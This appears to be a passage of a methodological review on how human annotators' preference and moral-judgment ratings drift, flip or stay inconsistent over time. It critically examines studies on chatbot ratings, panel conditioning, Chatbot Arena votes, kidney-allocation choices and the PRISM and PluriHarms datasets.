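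Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used this method with 63 researchers at Duke University. In each of two waves, typically about three weeks apart, every researcher rated six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea on a scale from 0 to 10. The human idea was the anchor, so it was the same in both waves. After the first wave, the team tuned its system to the researchers' ratings and used the tuned system to select the AI ideas for the second wave.

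Ratings of the AI ideas rose by 0.29 points after tuning, but the rating of the unchanged anchor rose by 0.44. After correction, the AI ideas scored 0.16 points lower than before. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain disappears once drift in human judgment is accounted for.

The evidence for drift is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the anchor's rise runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise may be due to chance. The interval for the corrected change runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so a real gain of 0.29 is possible. The weight the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity also did not change significantly.

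Each researcher rated only one anchor, and a single rating contains a lot of error. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points before they could be confident that the change was real. If each person rated 20 anchors and the errors were independent, an average shift of about one point would be enough.

The method assumes that people's opinion of the anchor hasn't changed. A reply about the father who won't stop driving would therefore be a poor anchor for a study of values, because annotators who came to care more about independence would rate it differently. A reply about removing limescale from a kettle would be safer. If ratings of both kinds of reply fall by half a point, annotators have probably become stricter. If only ratings of replies about the father fall, the cause is something specific to those cases. This assumes that annotators'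 standards for replies about kettles and about family conflicts change together, which a developer can check by using anchors on several neutral topics.

Patients can't re-experience in April the tiredness they felt in January, so health researchers often use a then-test, in which patients look back and rate their earlier state again by their present standards. Researchers treat the difference between the two ratings as recalibration, but it may also reflect poor memory. Chatbot replies don't have this problem because a developer can save the text and show it again.

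Vignettes are useful when people rate their own experience. Suppose Marta rates her satisfaction with her chatbot at 5 in January and 4 in July. Each time, she also reads about Anna, whose chatbot answers most questions correctly but often lectures her, and rates how satisfied she would be in Anna's place. If this rating also falls from 5 to 4, Marta has probably become stricter, and her experience may be no worse.

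The vignette method assumes that Marta judges Anna's case by the same standard as her own. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* adds that ratings can change for irrelevant reasons if a vignette describes something people haven't experienced. In the health studies that Sawatzky and colleagues reviewed, researchers took changed vignette ratings as evidence of reprioritisation, a change in what people value. Marta's lower rating of Anna's case could likewise mean that she has come to dislike being lectured, rather than that her scale has become stricter. Using several vignettes that differ in what is wrong with the chatbot would help, because a stricter scale should lower all the ratings, while a new dislike of lecturing should lower only some of them.

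### When repeated questions change the answers

Panel conditioning is a change in people's answers, opinions or behaviour that comes from taking part in the panel. Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2022), in *Do Response Effects Change Over Time?*, distinguish learning how surveys work from learning about the content of particular questions. If Marta learns which answers let her finish quickly, only her reports change. But being asked about elderly drivers every three months may also make her think and read about them and form a firmer opinion. That would be a real change in her preferences, and it would make her less like the people she is supposed to represent.

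Repeated questions can also change what people do. *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency* (Cornesse, Blom and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which unemployed people took part in more government job programmes because they were in a panel about employment. Official records confirmed that their behaviour had changed, not just their answers.

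A developer can detect conditioning by comparing experienced annotators with new ones from the same population. Suppose 60% of the panel choose reply A in January and 48% choose it in October, after four waves. If 55% of a new group choose A in October, the population has probably moved by about 5 points. The other 7 points are specific to the panel.

Some of those 7 points may come from dropout, because the fresh group is compared only with panel members who stayed. The developer should check whether the people who left had answered differently in January from those who stayed. Ideally, the developer would also recruit everyone at the start and randomly choose some to wait until October, so that the two groups don't differ in how or when they were recruited.

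Cornesse and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind in the German Internet Panel, which normally surveys its members every two months. In 2020 they invited 5,598 randomly chosen members to an extra survey about the COVID-19 pandemic every week for 16 weeks. The other 799 continued as usual. The researchers made 112 comparisons between the two groups' answers to the regular surveys, up to a year and a half after the extra surveys began.

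Only five differences passed a strict test that allowed for the large number of comparisons, and four of them were about the pandemic. People who had taken the extra surveys felt less personally threatened by COVID-19, by 0.81 points on an 11-point scale, and thought they were less likely to catch it. But they were more concerned about COVID-19 in general, by 0.22 points on a 4-point scale, and more in favour of giving the German states greater powers in a pandemic. They also reported feeling less depressed.

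Conditioning may matter more than Cornesse and colleagues conclude. They call it a minor issue and attribute most of the other differences to chance, but without the strict correction, 21 of the 112 comparisons were significant, when chance alone would produce about six. The share of comparisons that were significant was 36% for questions that mentioned COVID-19, 21% for other questions taken from the extra surveys, and 11% for unrelated questions. With only 799 people in the control group, the strict test would usually miss a five-point difference on a yes-or-no question. However, many of the comparisons involved the same people and similar questions, so one chance difference between the groups could produce several significant results.

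The experiment also can't show how the first few surveys affect people, because even the newest members had already been invited to ten regular waves. *Panel conditioning in difficult attitudinal questions* (Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel, 2013) compared trained respondents with novices. The novices said "don't know" more often, but the preferences the two groups expressed did not differ systematically.

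Annotators may be more exposed to conditioning than survey panels, because they judge similar items for hours. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people labelled tweets as hateful or offensive and flagged fewer of them as the task went on. The design could not show whether they had become tired, bored or used to the content. The effect could mislead a developer if annotators judged one topic early and another late, so the order should be random.

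### Different annotators in each wave

When annotator turnover changes a group's average score, a developer can work out how much of the change comes from people leaving and how much from people joining. Suppose 60 strict annotators always give reply B a 4, and 40 lenient ones always give it a 6. Between January and July, 30 of the strict annotators leave, and 10 strict and 20 lenient annotators replace them.

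| Annotators | Number | Average in January | Average in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed | 70 | 5.14 | 5.14 |
| Left | 30 | 4.00 | – |
| Joined | 30 | – | 5.33 |
| Whole pool | 100 in each wave | 4.80 | 5.20 |

Most of the 0.4-point rise in the pool's average comes from people leaving. If nobody had replaced them, the average would still have gone up from 4.80 to 5.14.

Looking only at the 70 people who stayed, and comparing each person's July answers with their own earlier ones, removes this false change. It doesn't show how the 30 who left would have answered in July, and they may have left for a reason related to their opinions. For example, people who find chatbot replies irritating may be quicker to quit a job reading them.

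A fixed group of annotators can stop representing current users. *Health in Germany*, which describes plans for a national health panel, points out that migration, births and deaths can make an existing panel unrepresentative of the current population. A developer should follow the same annotators to learn whether individuals have changed, add new ones to learn what users prefer now, and report the two results separately.

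### Newer models and higher standards

People who have used better chatbots may judge an old reply more harshly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad". The team analysed about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only pairs of models whose versions didn't change.

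For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Across the fourteen pairs that received many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it went up for every pair.

| Votes compared, always on unchanged models | Rise in "both are bad" per month |
|---|---|
| All votes on the same pair | 1.71 points |
| Votes by the same voter over time | 1.90 points |
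| Votes by the same voter on the same pair | 2.30 points |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 points |

Returning voters became harsher, so a change in who votes can't explain the whole rise in harshness. First-time voters, who had no experience of voting on the site, also became harsher, so that experience can't be the only cause either.

Preferences between the two models were much more stable. In 2024, among people who chose one of the two answers, the share choosing the stronger model's answer showed no trend, while "both are bad" rose by 1.91 points a month. We would expect this if voters pick the better answer but reject both when neither meets their standard. Suppose Marta thinks answer A deserves a 6 and answer B a 5. If her standard is 4, she chooses A. If it rises to 7, she rejects both, although she still prefers A. In 2023 the stronger model's share had fallen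 by several points, but those months had few votes, and they covered a small set of early models.

Part of the rise could still have other causes. Visitors write their own prompts, so the answers changed even though the models didn't. Adjusting for the language, topic and difficulty of the prompts hardly changed the result, but the data don't include the prompts themselves. The researchers identified voters by network address, which several people may share. They also can't tell whether voters raised their standards or learned to spot more flaws.

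The study also doesn't prove that better models caused the harsher votes. The average quality of the models on the site rose at an almost constant rate, so anything else that grew over those months would fit the votes equally well. Voters weren't harsher immediately after seeing a strong model, which suggests that any effect of better models builds up slowly. The overall share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last, although the models had improved greatly.

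Chen and colleagues also show that anchors can remove most of the drift. They had enough votes to follow 18 unchanged models, and "both are bad" rose significantly for 17 of them. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include it and subtracted this from the votes on its own pairs. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

These results favour pairwise comparisons over ratings such as "acceptable" when a developer combines data from different years. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard that rises equally for both replies doesn't affect the choice between them. But standards can rise for one quality and not for others. If using newer chatbots has led Marta to expect tact, her opinion of blunt reply A will fall more than her opinion of reply B, and she may switch to B. Her choice alone doesn't show whether she has come to care more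 about tact or has only learned how tactful a chatbot can be.

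## Repeated moral choices about kidney allocation

In two studies by researchers at Duke University and elsewhere, people chose, over several days, which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Developers could train an AI system on such choices to help allocate organs. The researchers showed some pairs of patients many times, and people changed their answers fairly often in both studies, but neither study establishes that anyone's values changed.

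### Ten sessions in two weeks

Kyle Boerstler and colleagues ran the earlier and smaller study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024). They asked people to complete ten sessions in two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. In the first experiment, the patients differed in up to four features, such as past crimes. In the second, they differed in up to five, such as years on the waiting list. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions swapped at random and the features reordered. The team analysed only people who had answered at least half of the questions, which left 19 of 30 in the first experiment and 52 of 82 in the second.

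Across the two experiments, people departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time on controversial pairs. In the second experiment, they did so at most 1% of the time on pairs where almost everyone agreed. Only 5 of the 52 participants in that experiment never changed an answer on any of the six pairs.

Misclicks probably explain little of this inconsistency. In the second experiment, people had to confirm each choice in a separate window, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause either. On one controversial pair, people averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. Jenke and King's respondents, by contrast, switched answers most when they responded within two seconds.

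The clearest pattern was that people changed their answers more often when the two options were close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, then used those weights to score the two patients in each repeated pair. On the controversial pairs, people were more consistent when the scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern for someone whose preferences never change. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, 29% of people reversed their answer when they repeated a choice between options they valued almost equally.

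### Response stability

Keswani and colleagues used a similar design with many more people. They planned five sessions, up to three days apart. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, with eight features per patient. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the analysis covers the 404 who completed at least three valid sessions.

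In one of the six pairs, patient B has three dependent children, two convictions for violent crimes and a habit of one drink a day. Patient A has no children, convictions or drinking habit, but is obese. The two are the same in every other respect. Suppose Marta, the annotator from the earlier examples, judges this pair ten times over five sessions and picks patient B eight times. Her response stability is the share of her answers that match her more frequent choice:

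$$\text{response stability} = \frac{8}{10} = 0.8.$$

Response instability is the remaining 0.2. In the study, its average ranged from 6% to 20%. It was lower on the two pairs where most features favoured the same patient and higher on the four with more even trade-offs.

These percentages measure instability, which can differ from the flip rate. If everybody chose one patient 80% of the time, instability would be 20%, but the flip rate would be 32%, as in the earlier table. If 40% of people chose at random and the rest always chose the same patient, both would be 20%. The measure also overstates the stability of people who answer at random. Over ten answers, one patient will usually get more than five of their choices by chance, so their response stability averages 0.62 rather than 0.5.

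Response stability also ignores the order of the answers, which matters for telling change from error. Marta could reach 0.8 in these two ways, among others:

| Her two answers in each of sessions 1 to 5 | Response stability | Sessions in which her answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| BB, BB, BB, BB, AA | 0.8 | 0 of 5 |
| BB, AB, BB, BA, BB | 0.8 | 2 of 5 |

If a participant answers B eight times and then A twice in session five, she may have changed her mind, or she may have been in an unusual mood that day. If her two A answers come in different sessions, and she also answers B on each of those days, response error is more likely.

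The design is therefore suited to comparing flips within a session with flips between sessions. But neither the paper nor its appendix reports the two separately. In their second experiment, Boerstler and colleagues showed each repeated pair twice per session, partly to test stability within sessions, but their main results also pool all the answers.

Suppose 25% of answers to a hard pair flip between sessions. If 25% also flip within a session, error alone explains the flips between sessions, and the earlier formula for separating error from change gives a change rate of zero. If only 15% flip within a session, the formula gives a change rate of about 14%. Researchers could then check whether the flip rate rises with the number of days between sessions, as it should if the changes last.

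The sample is large enough for a useful comparison. With 404 people, four hard pairs and at least three sessions each, there should be at least about 4,800 within-session repeats. Keswani and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could do the calculation.

### Model stability

The six repeated pairs are only a small part of what people judged. To use all the answers, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each person's 60 choices in each session. The model gives each feature a weight and predicts which patient the person would choose.

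Suppose Marta's model for session one adds a point for each dependent child and subtracts a point for each conviction, and the other features matter little. Patient B scores 3 − 2 = 1 and patient A scores 0, so the model predicts that she will choose B. Her model for session five subtracts two points for each conviction instead. Patient B now scores 3 − 4 = −1, so the model predicts that she will choose A.

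To compare two such models, the researchers had both predict choices for 10,000 random pairs. They then corrected the share of matching predictions, $p_{\text{obs}}$, for the share expected by chance, $p_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

If Marta's two models agree on 85% of the pairs and each picks patient A half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so her model stability is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.70. A value of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance.

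Either measure can change without the other. Marta might start to care more about the waiting list, which would change her model but not her answers to repeated pairs in which both patients have waited equally long. She might also keep the same weights throughout but answer a repeated pair inconsistently because the two patients score almost equally under those weights.

Model stability was lower when more time passed between two sessions, with a correlation of −0.12. Keswani and colleagues take this as evidence that people's decision-making changed over time. The paper's text calls the correlation positive, but the reported number is negative, and the researchers' interpretation fits a negative correlation.

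### How much fitted models vary by chance

A model with eight weights fitted to only 60 choices will differ between sessions even if the person doesn't change. To show how large this effect can be, Boerstler and colleagues invented a participant who follows a fixed list of rules. The kidney goes to whoever has waited longer or, if the waits are equal, to whoever has more elderly dependents, and so on. They applied the rules to the pairs that real people had seen and fitted a logistic model to each session. In the second experiment, models from different sessions agreed on only 89% of all possible pairs.

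For real people the figure was 83%. Boerstler and colleagues conclude from such gaps that people may change how they decide between sessions. But their invented participant never makes a mistake, and mistakes make fitted models less accurate. A person might weigh eight independent features the same way in every session but depart from their usual choice on 16% of random pairs. A standard approximation suggests models fitted to 60 of this person's choices from each of two sessions would agree about 85% of the time. Marta's model stability of 0.70 could therefore arise without any change in her values.

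Boerstler and colleagues were also surprised that models of the same person, each based on a single session, agreed only about five percentage points more often than models of different people. This comparison makes people look less consistent than they are, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so varied less by chance.

A fairer test would be to divide each session's choices at random into two halves and fit a model to each half. If models from the same session agree as often as models from different sessions, chance and error explain the disagreement between sessions. If models from the same session agree more often, something changed between the sessions.

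The correlation of −0.12 is harder to explain by chance errors in fitting the models. The errors in two models should be equally unrelated whether the sessions were two days apart or eight, so they cannot produce a decline over time. Dropout could affect the result, because the 132 people who completed five sessions supply about half of the session pairs and most of the longest gaps. But people who stay are probably more consistent than average, which would tend to hide a decline. Some people's decision-making probably did shift gradually, but the shift was small, since the time between sessions accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in the ranking of model stability.

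A logistic model may also misdescribe how people decide, because it assumes that each extra unit of a feature counts the same. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 lay people about kidney choices and found that half of them used thresholds or other non-linear rules. If Marta ignores one or two drinks a day but rejects anyone who has four, her fitted weight for alcohol will depend on which patients appear in a session. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) applies models built from such rules to Boerstler and colleagues' data and reports high accuracy. Fitting rule-based models to each session would show whether some of the apparent change comes from using the wrong kind of model.

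### Fatigue or learning

Keswani and colleagues divided their 404 participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups:

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started with a fairly simple rule and relied on fewer features over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with a more complex rule and also simplified it |
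| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, with large shifts in their weights |

The boundaries between the groups are less meaningful than they look. Keswani and colleagues calculate a person's overall model stability by adding up the values for each pair of consecutive sessions. Under the printed formula, someone with a value of 0.70 for every pair scores 2.8 after five sessions but only 1.4 after three. Some people may therefore count as unstable because they completed fewer sessions.

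The reported shift in weights also needs careful interpretation. It correlated at 0.74 with session number in the group that was unstable on both measures, but it is a running total of squared changes between sessions. Because squares can't be negative, the total would rise even if all the changes were chance variation in the fitted models.

The simplification among people with stable answers could be a real change in how they judged patients. Keswani and colleagues measured it by entropy, which is zero if only one feature matters and highest if all eight matter equally. Entropy fell modestly over the sessions in both groups with stable answers, with correlations of −0.23 and −0.19. Either fatigue or learning could explain this, as in the earlier example of Marta judging replies by a single feature. Dropout could also contribute, since average entropy would fall if people with complicated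 rules were more likely to leave.

Learning is plausible because most people have never had to decide who gets a kidney. In the interviews, 4 of the 20 participants changed an opinion as they talked through cases. But some people ignored features to make a decision easier, so a simple rule may not reflect careful thought.

The timing of the choices could help separate the explanations. A session took about 22 minutes, and the next one came about 45 hours later, so participants should have started it rested. If they went back to using more features then, fatigue probably caused the earlier simplification. If they kept the simpler rule, they may have learned what matters to them, or they may have lost interest in the whole study. To test for lost interest, researchers could pay some participants a bonus for careful explanations and see whether they start using the ignored features again.

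Participants' own accounts slightly support loss of effort over learning. After the fifth session, participants scored how much each feature had influenced them. These scores differed most from the models fitted to their choices in the two groups with stable answers, apparently because those participants scored more features as important than their choices reflected. If they had decided that only two or three features mattered, we would expect them to say so. But the difference between groups was barely significant, and it disappeared when participants ranked the features or described their strategy in words. People may also report that features influenced them because they think they ought to care about them.

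If fatigue is the cause, collecting answers from more people might not help. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that stressful conditions could shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction, so averaging would not cancel the shifts out, though they treat this as a possibility to check for. The effect would be similar if tired participants all stopped considering the same features.

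### Why unstable people are harder to predict

Keswani and colleagues also trained AI models to predict people's choices. Neural networks fitted to each person separately had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points.

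Much of this gap would exist without any change over time. If Marta departs from her usual choice 20% of the time, even a perfect model of her preferences will mispredict 20% of her answers. The noise also makes her preferences harder to learn.

If a model became less accurate over time, that would be better evidence of change. The researchers trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For people who were unstable on both measures, the error rate rose significantly in three of four cases as the number of questions since training increased.

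The rise in error rate was small compared with the existing gap between the groups. In the regression for models trained on session one, assuming its logarithms are natural, the error rate for the unstable group rises from about 27% after 10 questions to 31% after 240. For the stable group, it rises from about 15% to 17%. The gap therefore grows from about 12 points to about 14. Most of it was present by the next session, which fits a steady level of inconsistency better than values that keep drifting.

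Knowing how consistent people are does not help much in predicting their choices. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from the same Duke survey project and added each participant's stability as an input to its prediction models. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, sometimes up and sometimes down. A developer can use a stability score to identify people whose next answer is uncertain, but not to predict which patient they will choose.

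Keswani and colleagues argue that instability is not just random noise, because it is associated with how difficult people found a pair, how many features they used and how long they took. Random noise could produce at least the first two associations, because it causes more flips on close calls and makes the fitted weights look as if the person used more features.

The measure of difficulty is also partly circular. Inconsistent answers shrink a person's fitted weights, which brings the two patients' scores closer together and makes the pair look harder. Boerstler and colleagues largely avoided this by scaling everyone's weights to the same size, and they still found that people were less consistent when the two scores were close. The link with difficulty is therefore probably real, but it isn't evidence against noise as the explanation.

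### Dropout and duration

Fewer than a third of the people who started Keswani and colleagues' study are in the analysis, and only 9% completed all five sessions. If careless people left early, the study understates how unstable answers are. If people left because they found the choices upsetting, it may lack those who were most torn. Researchers could check for these biases by comparing how often people who left and people who stayed contradicted themselves within the first session, before most of the dropout.

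The study was also too short to show that a change lasted. People who completed all five sessions took about eight days on average, and those with three sessions took about four. A participant who began to favour parents in session four could have kept that view for years or lost it the following week. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that larger changes might appear over longer periods.

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), experts rescored a set of proposals after about three months. The scores stayed the same in 37.5% of cases, rose by one point in 37.5% and fell by one point in 25%. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so they could come from as few as eight scores. Without repeated scores from the same day, it's also unclear whether the experts' standards had changed or their scores would have varied that much within an hour.

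## Inconsistent ratings of language-model responses

Developers rarely ask annotators to judge the same chatbot reply twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore searched two existing datasets for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. They found many contradictions and concluded that annotators' responses often don't reflect genuine preferences. Some of the contradictions are striking, but most of those they counted are not changed answers to the same question.

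### Two datasets and a 15-point threshold

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't display it. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model, which gave two replies to each further message for the participant to rate.

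Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate prompts rather than replies. Participants imagined that an AI assistant had answered each prompt helpfully and accurately, and scored the harm from 0 to 100. Everyone rated all 150 prompts, and the whole task took a median of 65 minutes. The study did not repeat any prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar the prompts were in meaning. They looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

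### Similar prompts and different replies

The 673 PluriHarms cases come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the pairs to be equivalent. In the other four, they considered one prompt more harmful. For example, one prompt asked how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and the other asked the same about teenagers. In 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the person scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, which reflects a real difference between the prompts rather than a contradiction.

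Such cases are likely because of how Li and colleagues built their prompts. A language model wrote 11 versions of each starting prompt on the same topic, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and the final set could include two versions of the same starting prompt. Two prompts may therefore have similar wording because the researchers wanted to vary only the harm.

The three equivalent pairs are a better test. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. But the group's average score also differed between these two prompts (79.6 against 64.7), so other people may have seen a difference in meaning.

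In another of the three pairs, both prompts ask how to find weaknesses in an app, but only one adds "without exploiting them". Ghafouri and colleagues treat a similar phrase as a meaningful difference in a pair about self-injury. They also ran a survey with equivalent prompts, in which two of the 15 participants (about 13%) changed their score by 15 points or more.

The PRISM figure has a similar problem. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical replies. The rest involved different replies, which people may have good reason to score differently.

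Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 19.9%. The higher figure seems to come from a much larger pool in an appendix, where 54.9% of 43,933 pairs differed by at least 15 points. Exact repeats are rare in PRISM, so nearly all of these pairs must involve different replies. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that PRISM participants gave an average of 81.7 to the replies they chose and 54.1 to the others. If Marta gave 30 to the blunt reply about her client's father and 75 to the gentler one, this method would count her as inconsistent, although she had only preferred one reply to the other.

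### Forty-four repeated ratings

To find true repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which one person had rated the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted the cases into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example | One person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no opinion to report | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
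| Constructed preference: a judgment put together on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: a misread reply or misunderstood task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference that has not yet settled | 1 | Agreement that no one who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63 and 85 |

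Non-attitudes make up 57% of these 44 cases, which include only people whose scores for identical replies differed by at least 15 points. Because people who gave identical replies similar scores were left out, the percentage cannot be used to estimate how many ratings lack an opinion behind them. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are overall.

The categories also depend heavily on the content of the exchange. For each case, the researchers asked, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such content. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like were classified as non-attitudes, which is close to what the coding rules imply. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether someone had no opinion, slipped with the slider, or didn't know how to score a good greeting out of 100.

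None of the 18 cases about subjective questions, contested values or set tasks counted as a non-attitude. The classification therefore does not support the idea that people lack opinions on value questions, although only four of the cases concerned contested values.

Ghafouri and colleagues say the ratings were made on different occasions, but PRISM's design suggests that people rated many of the replies side by side. The opening replies in a conversation came from different models, so two replies from the same model must come from separate conversations or from later in one conversation. Several of the examples, such as a user's thanks for advice, clearly come from the middle of a conversation. At that stage, participants always saw two replies from one model, which could be identical.

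If so, a large gap is good evidence of response error rather than changed values. Some participants may also have moved the sliders apart just to pick one of two identical texts. Either way, the gap is weak evidence of whether a preference would last until the following week.

Kirk and colleagues found much smaller differences in their own check. They identified 44 cases, apparently all from opening messages, in which one person rated identical replies to the same prompt. Most of these replies came from closely related models. The two scores differed by 5.8 points on average, and by no more than 1 point in half the cases. When different people rated identical replies, their highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average. People therefore agreed with themselves far more than with one another, though it is easy to be consistent when both replies are on the screen.

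### Consistent annotators or strict ones

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined what happens when a developer leaves out inconsistent annotators. For this they used a different measure, because PluriHarms has no repeated prompts. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random set of the person's ratings}}.$$

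Annotators with a ratio below the median rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other half did. Across annotators, the ratio and the average harm rating correlated at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are systematically more permissive, and that removing them flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

But this ratio measures how differently a person rates different prompts. Suppose Marta and a stricter colleague rate five prompts about self-harm, ranging from a question about warning signs to a request for methods. Marta gives them scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and her colleague gives them 80, 90, 90, 95 and 100. The variance is 800 for Marta and 44 for her colleague. If a random set of either person's ratings has an expected variance of 1,000, Marta's ratio is 0.80 and her colleague's is 0.04. Marta looks far less consistent, although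 both might repeat their own scores exactly if asked again.

Someone who rates almost everything on a dangerous topic near 100 has little room to vary, so strict annotators will tend to look consistent. This alone could produce much of the negative correlation. In the researchers' statistical model, themes also accounted for about half of the unexplained variance in the ratio, and annotators for about a tenth. We would expect themes to matter more if the ratio mainly reflects how much the prompts within a theme differ in harm.

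Removing annotators would also change the overall average by less than the headline 13.2 points. That figure is the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the average by only half as much, or 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and labeled each prompt by their majority vote on whether it scored above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11 (7.3%). The two counts add up to 28 (18.7%), so the headline figure may include both.

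Some labels would flip whichever half of the annotators the developer kept, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, where a few votes decide the majority. Repeatedly splitting the annotators at random would show how many flips to expect by chance.

None of this shows that the consistent annotators are more accurate, since most of the prompts have no agreed level of harm. But Li and colleagues included three clearly harmful prompts and three clearly harmless ones, which received average ratings of 92 and 7. More accurate annotators should separate these two sets more sharply, while annotators who are only stricter should also give the harmless prompts higher scores. If strictness is the main difference, removing the "inconsistent" half would exclude people who sincerely consider many of the prompts acceptable. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question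 whether such filtering improves a reward model.

PluriHarms ratings also seem to follow a personal pattern. Li and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4.1 to predict individual ratings. Its average error was 19 points when it had seen examples of the person's own ratings and 25 when it had seen ratings averaged across people. Purely random answers would not produce this difference, although a person's habit of scoring high or low could account for part of it.

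### Replies to other explanations

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to several objections, including that a richer statistical model, with separate error rates for annotators and items, could account for the inconsistency. They reply that different causes need different remedies. A developer should discard an answer with no opinion behind it but rewrite a question that people misread. This is a good reason to look for causes. They also argue that ordinary noise models can't handle errors that lean towards leniency, but their evidence that errors lean this way comes from the inconsistency ratio.

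They accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on, as random utility models assume. But they worry that the same percentage could come from someone who has no opinion, or whose choice depends on wording or presentation order.

Another objection is that errors average out across many annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that aggregation may not remove systematic errors. For example, the word "override" may alarm most people.

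Li and colleagues doubt that inattention explains the results, because contradictions still occurred after they excluded the eight people who failed any of three attention checks. But passing three checks in an hour doesn't rule out lapses in between.

Ghafouri and colleagues address the cost of repeating items by arguing that even a small set would be informative, though they don't know how small it could be. They also concede that it is still unknown how common these problems are and how they affect trained models. In a more cautious abstract on the paper's conference listing, they write that the assumption of genuine preferences "warrants systematic examination". Their evidence supports that claim better than the stronger one that annotation responses often fail to reflect genuine preferences.

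### Preferences about a chatbot's memory

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a planned retest of preferences between chatbot replies. Participants compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One reply in each pair drew on stored information about the participant, and the other did not. Three days later, ten people judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices:

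| First judgment | Same reply preferred three days later | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The remaining 32% counts both reversed preferences and ties, because participants could also answer "about the same" in the second session. If there were no ties and nobody's preference changed, an error rate of 20% would explain the result. The study had no repeats within a session, so it can't separate error from change.

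The sample is too small to support firm conclusions. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for overall agreement would run from 57% to 79%. They all come from ten people, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. The people who returned may also differ from the other participants.

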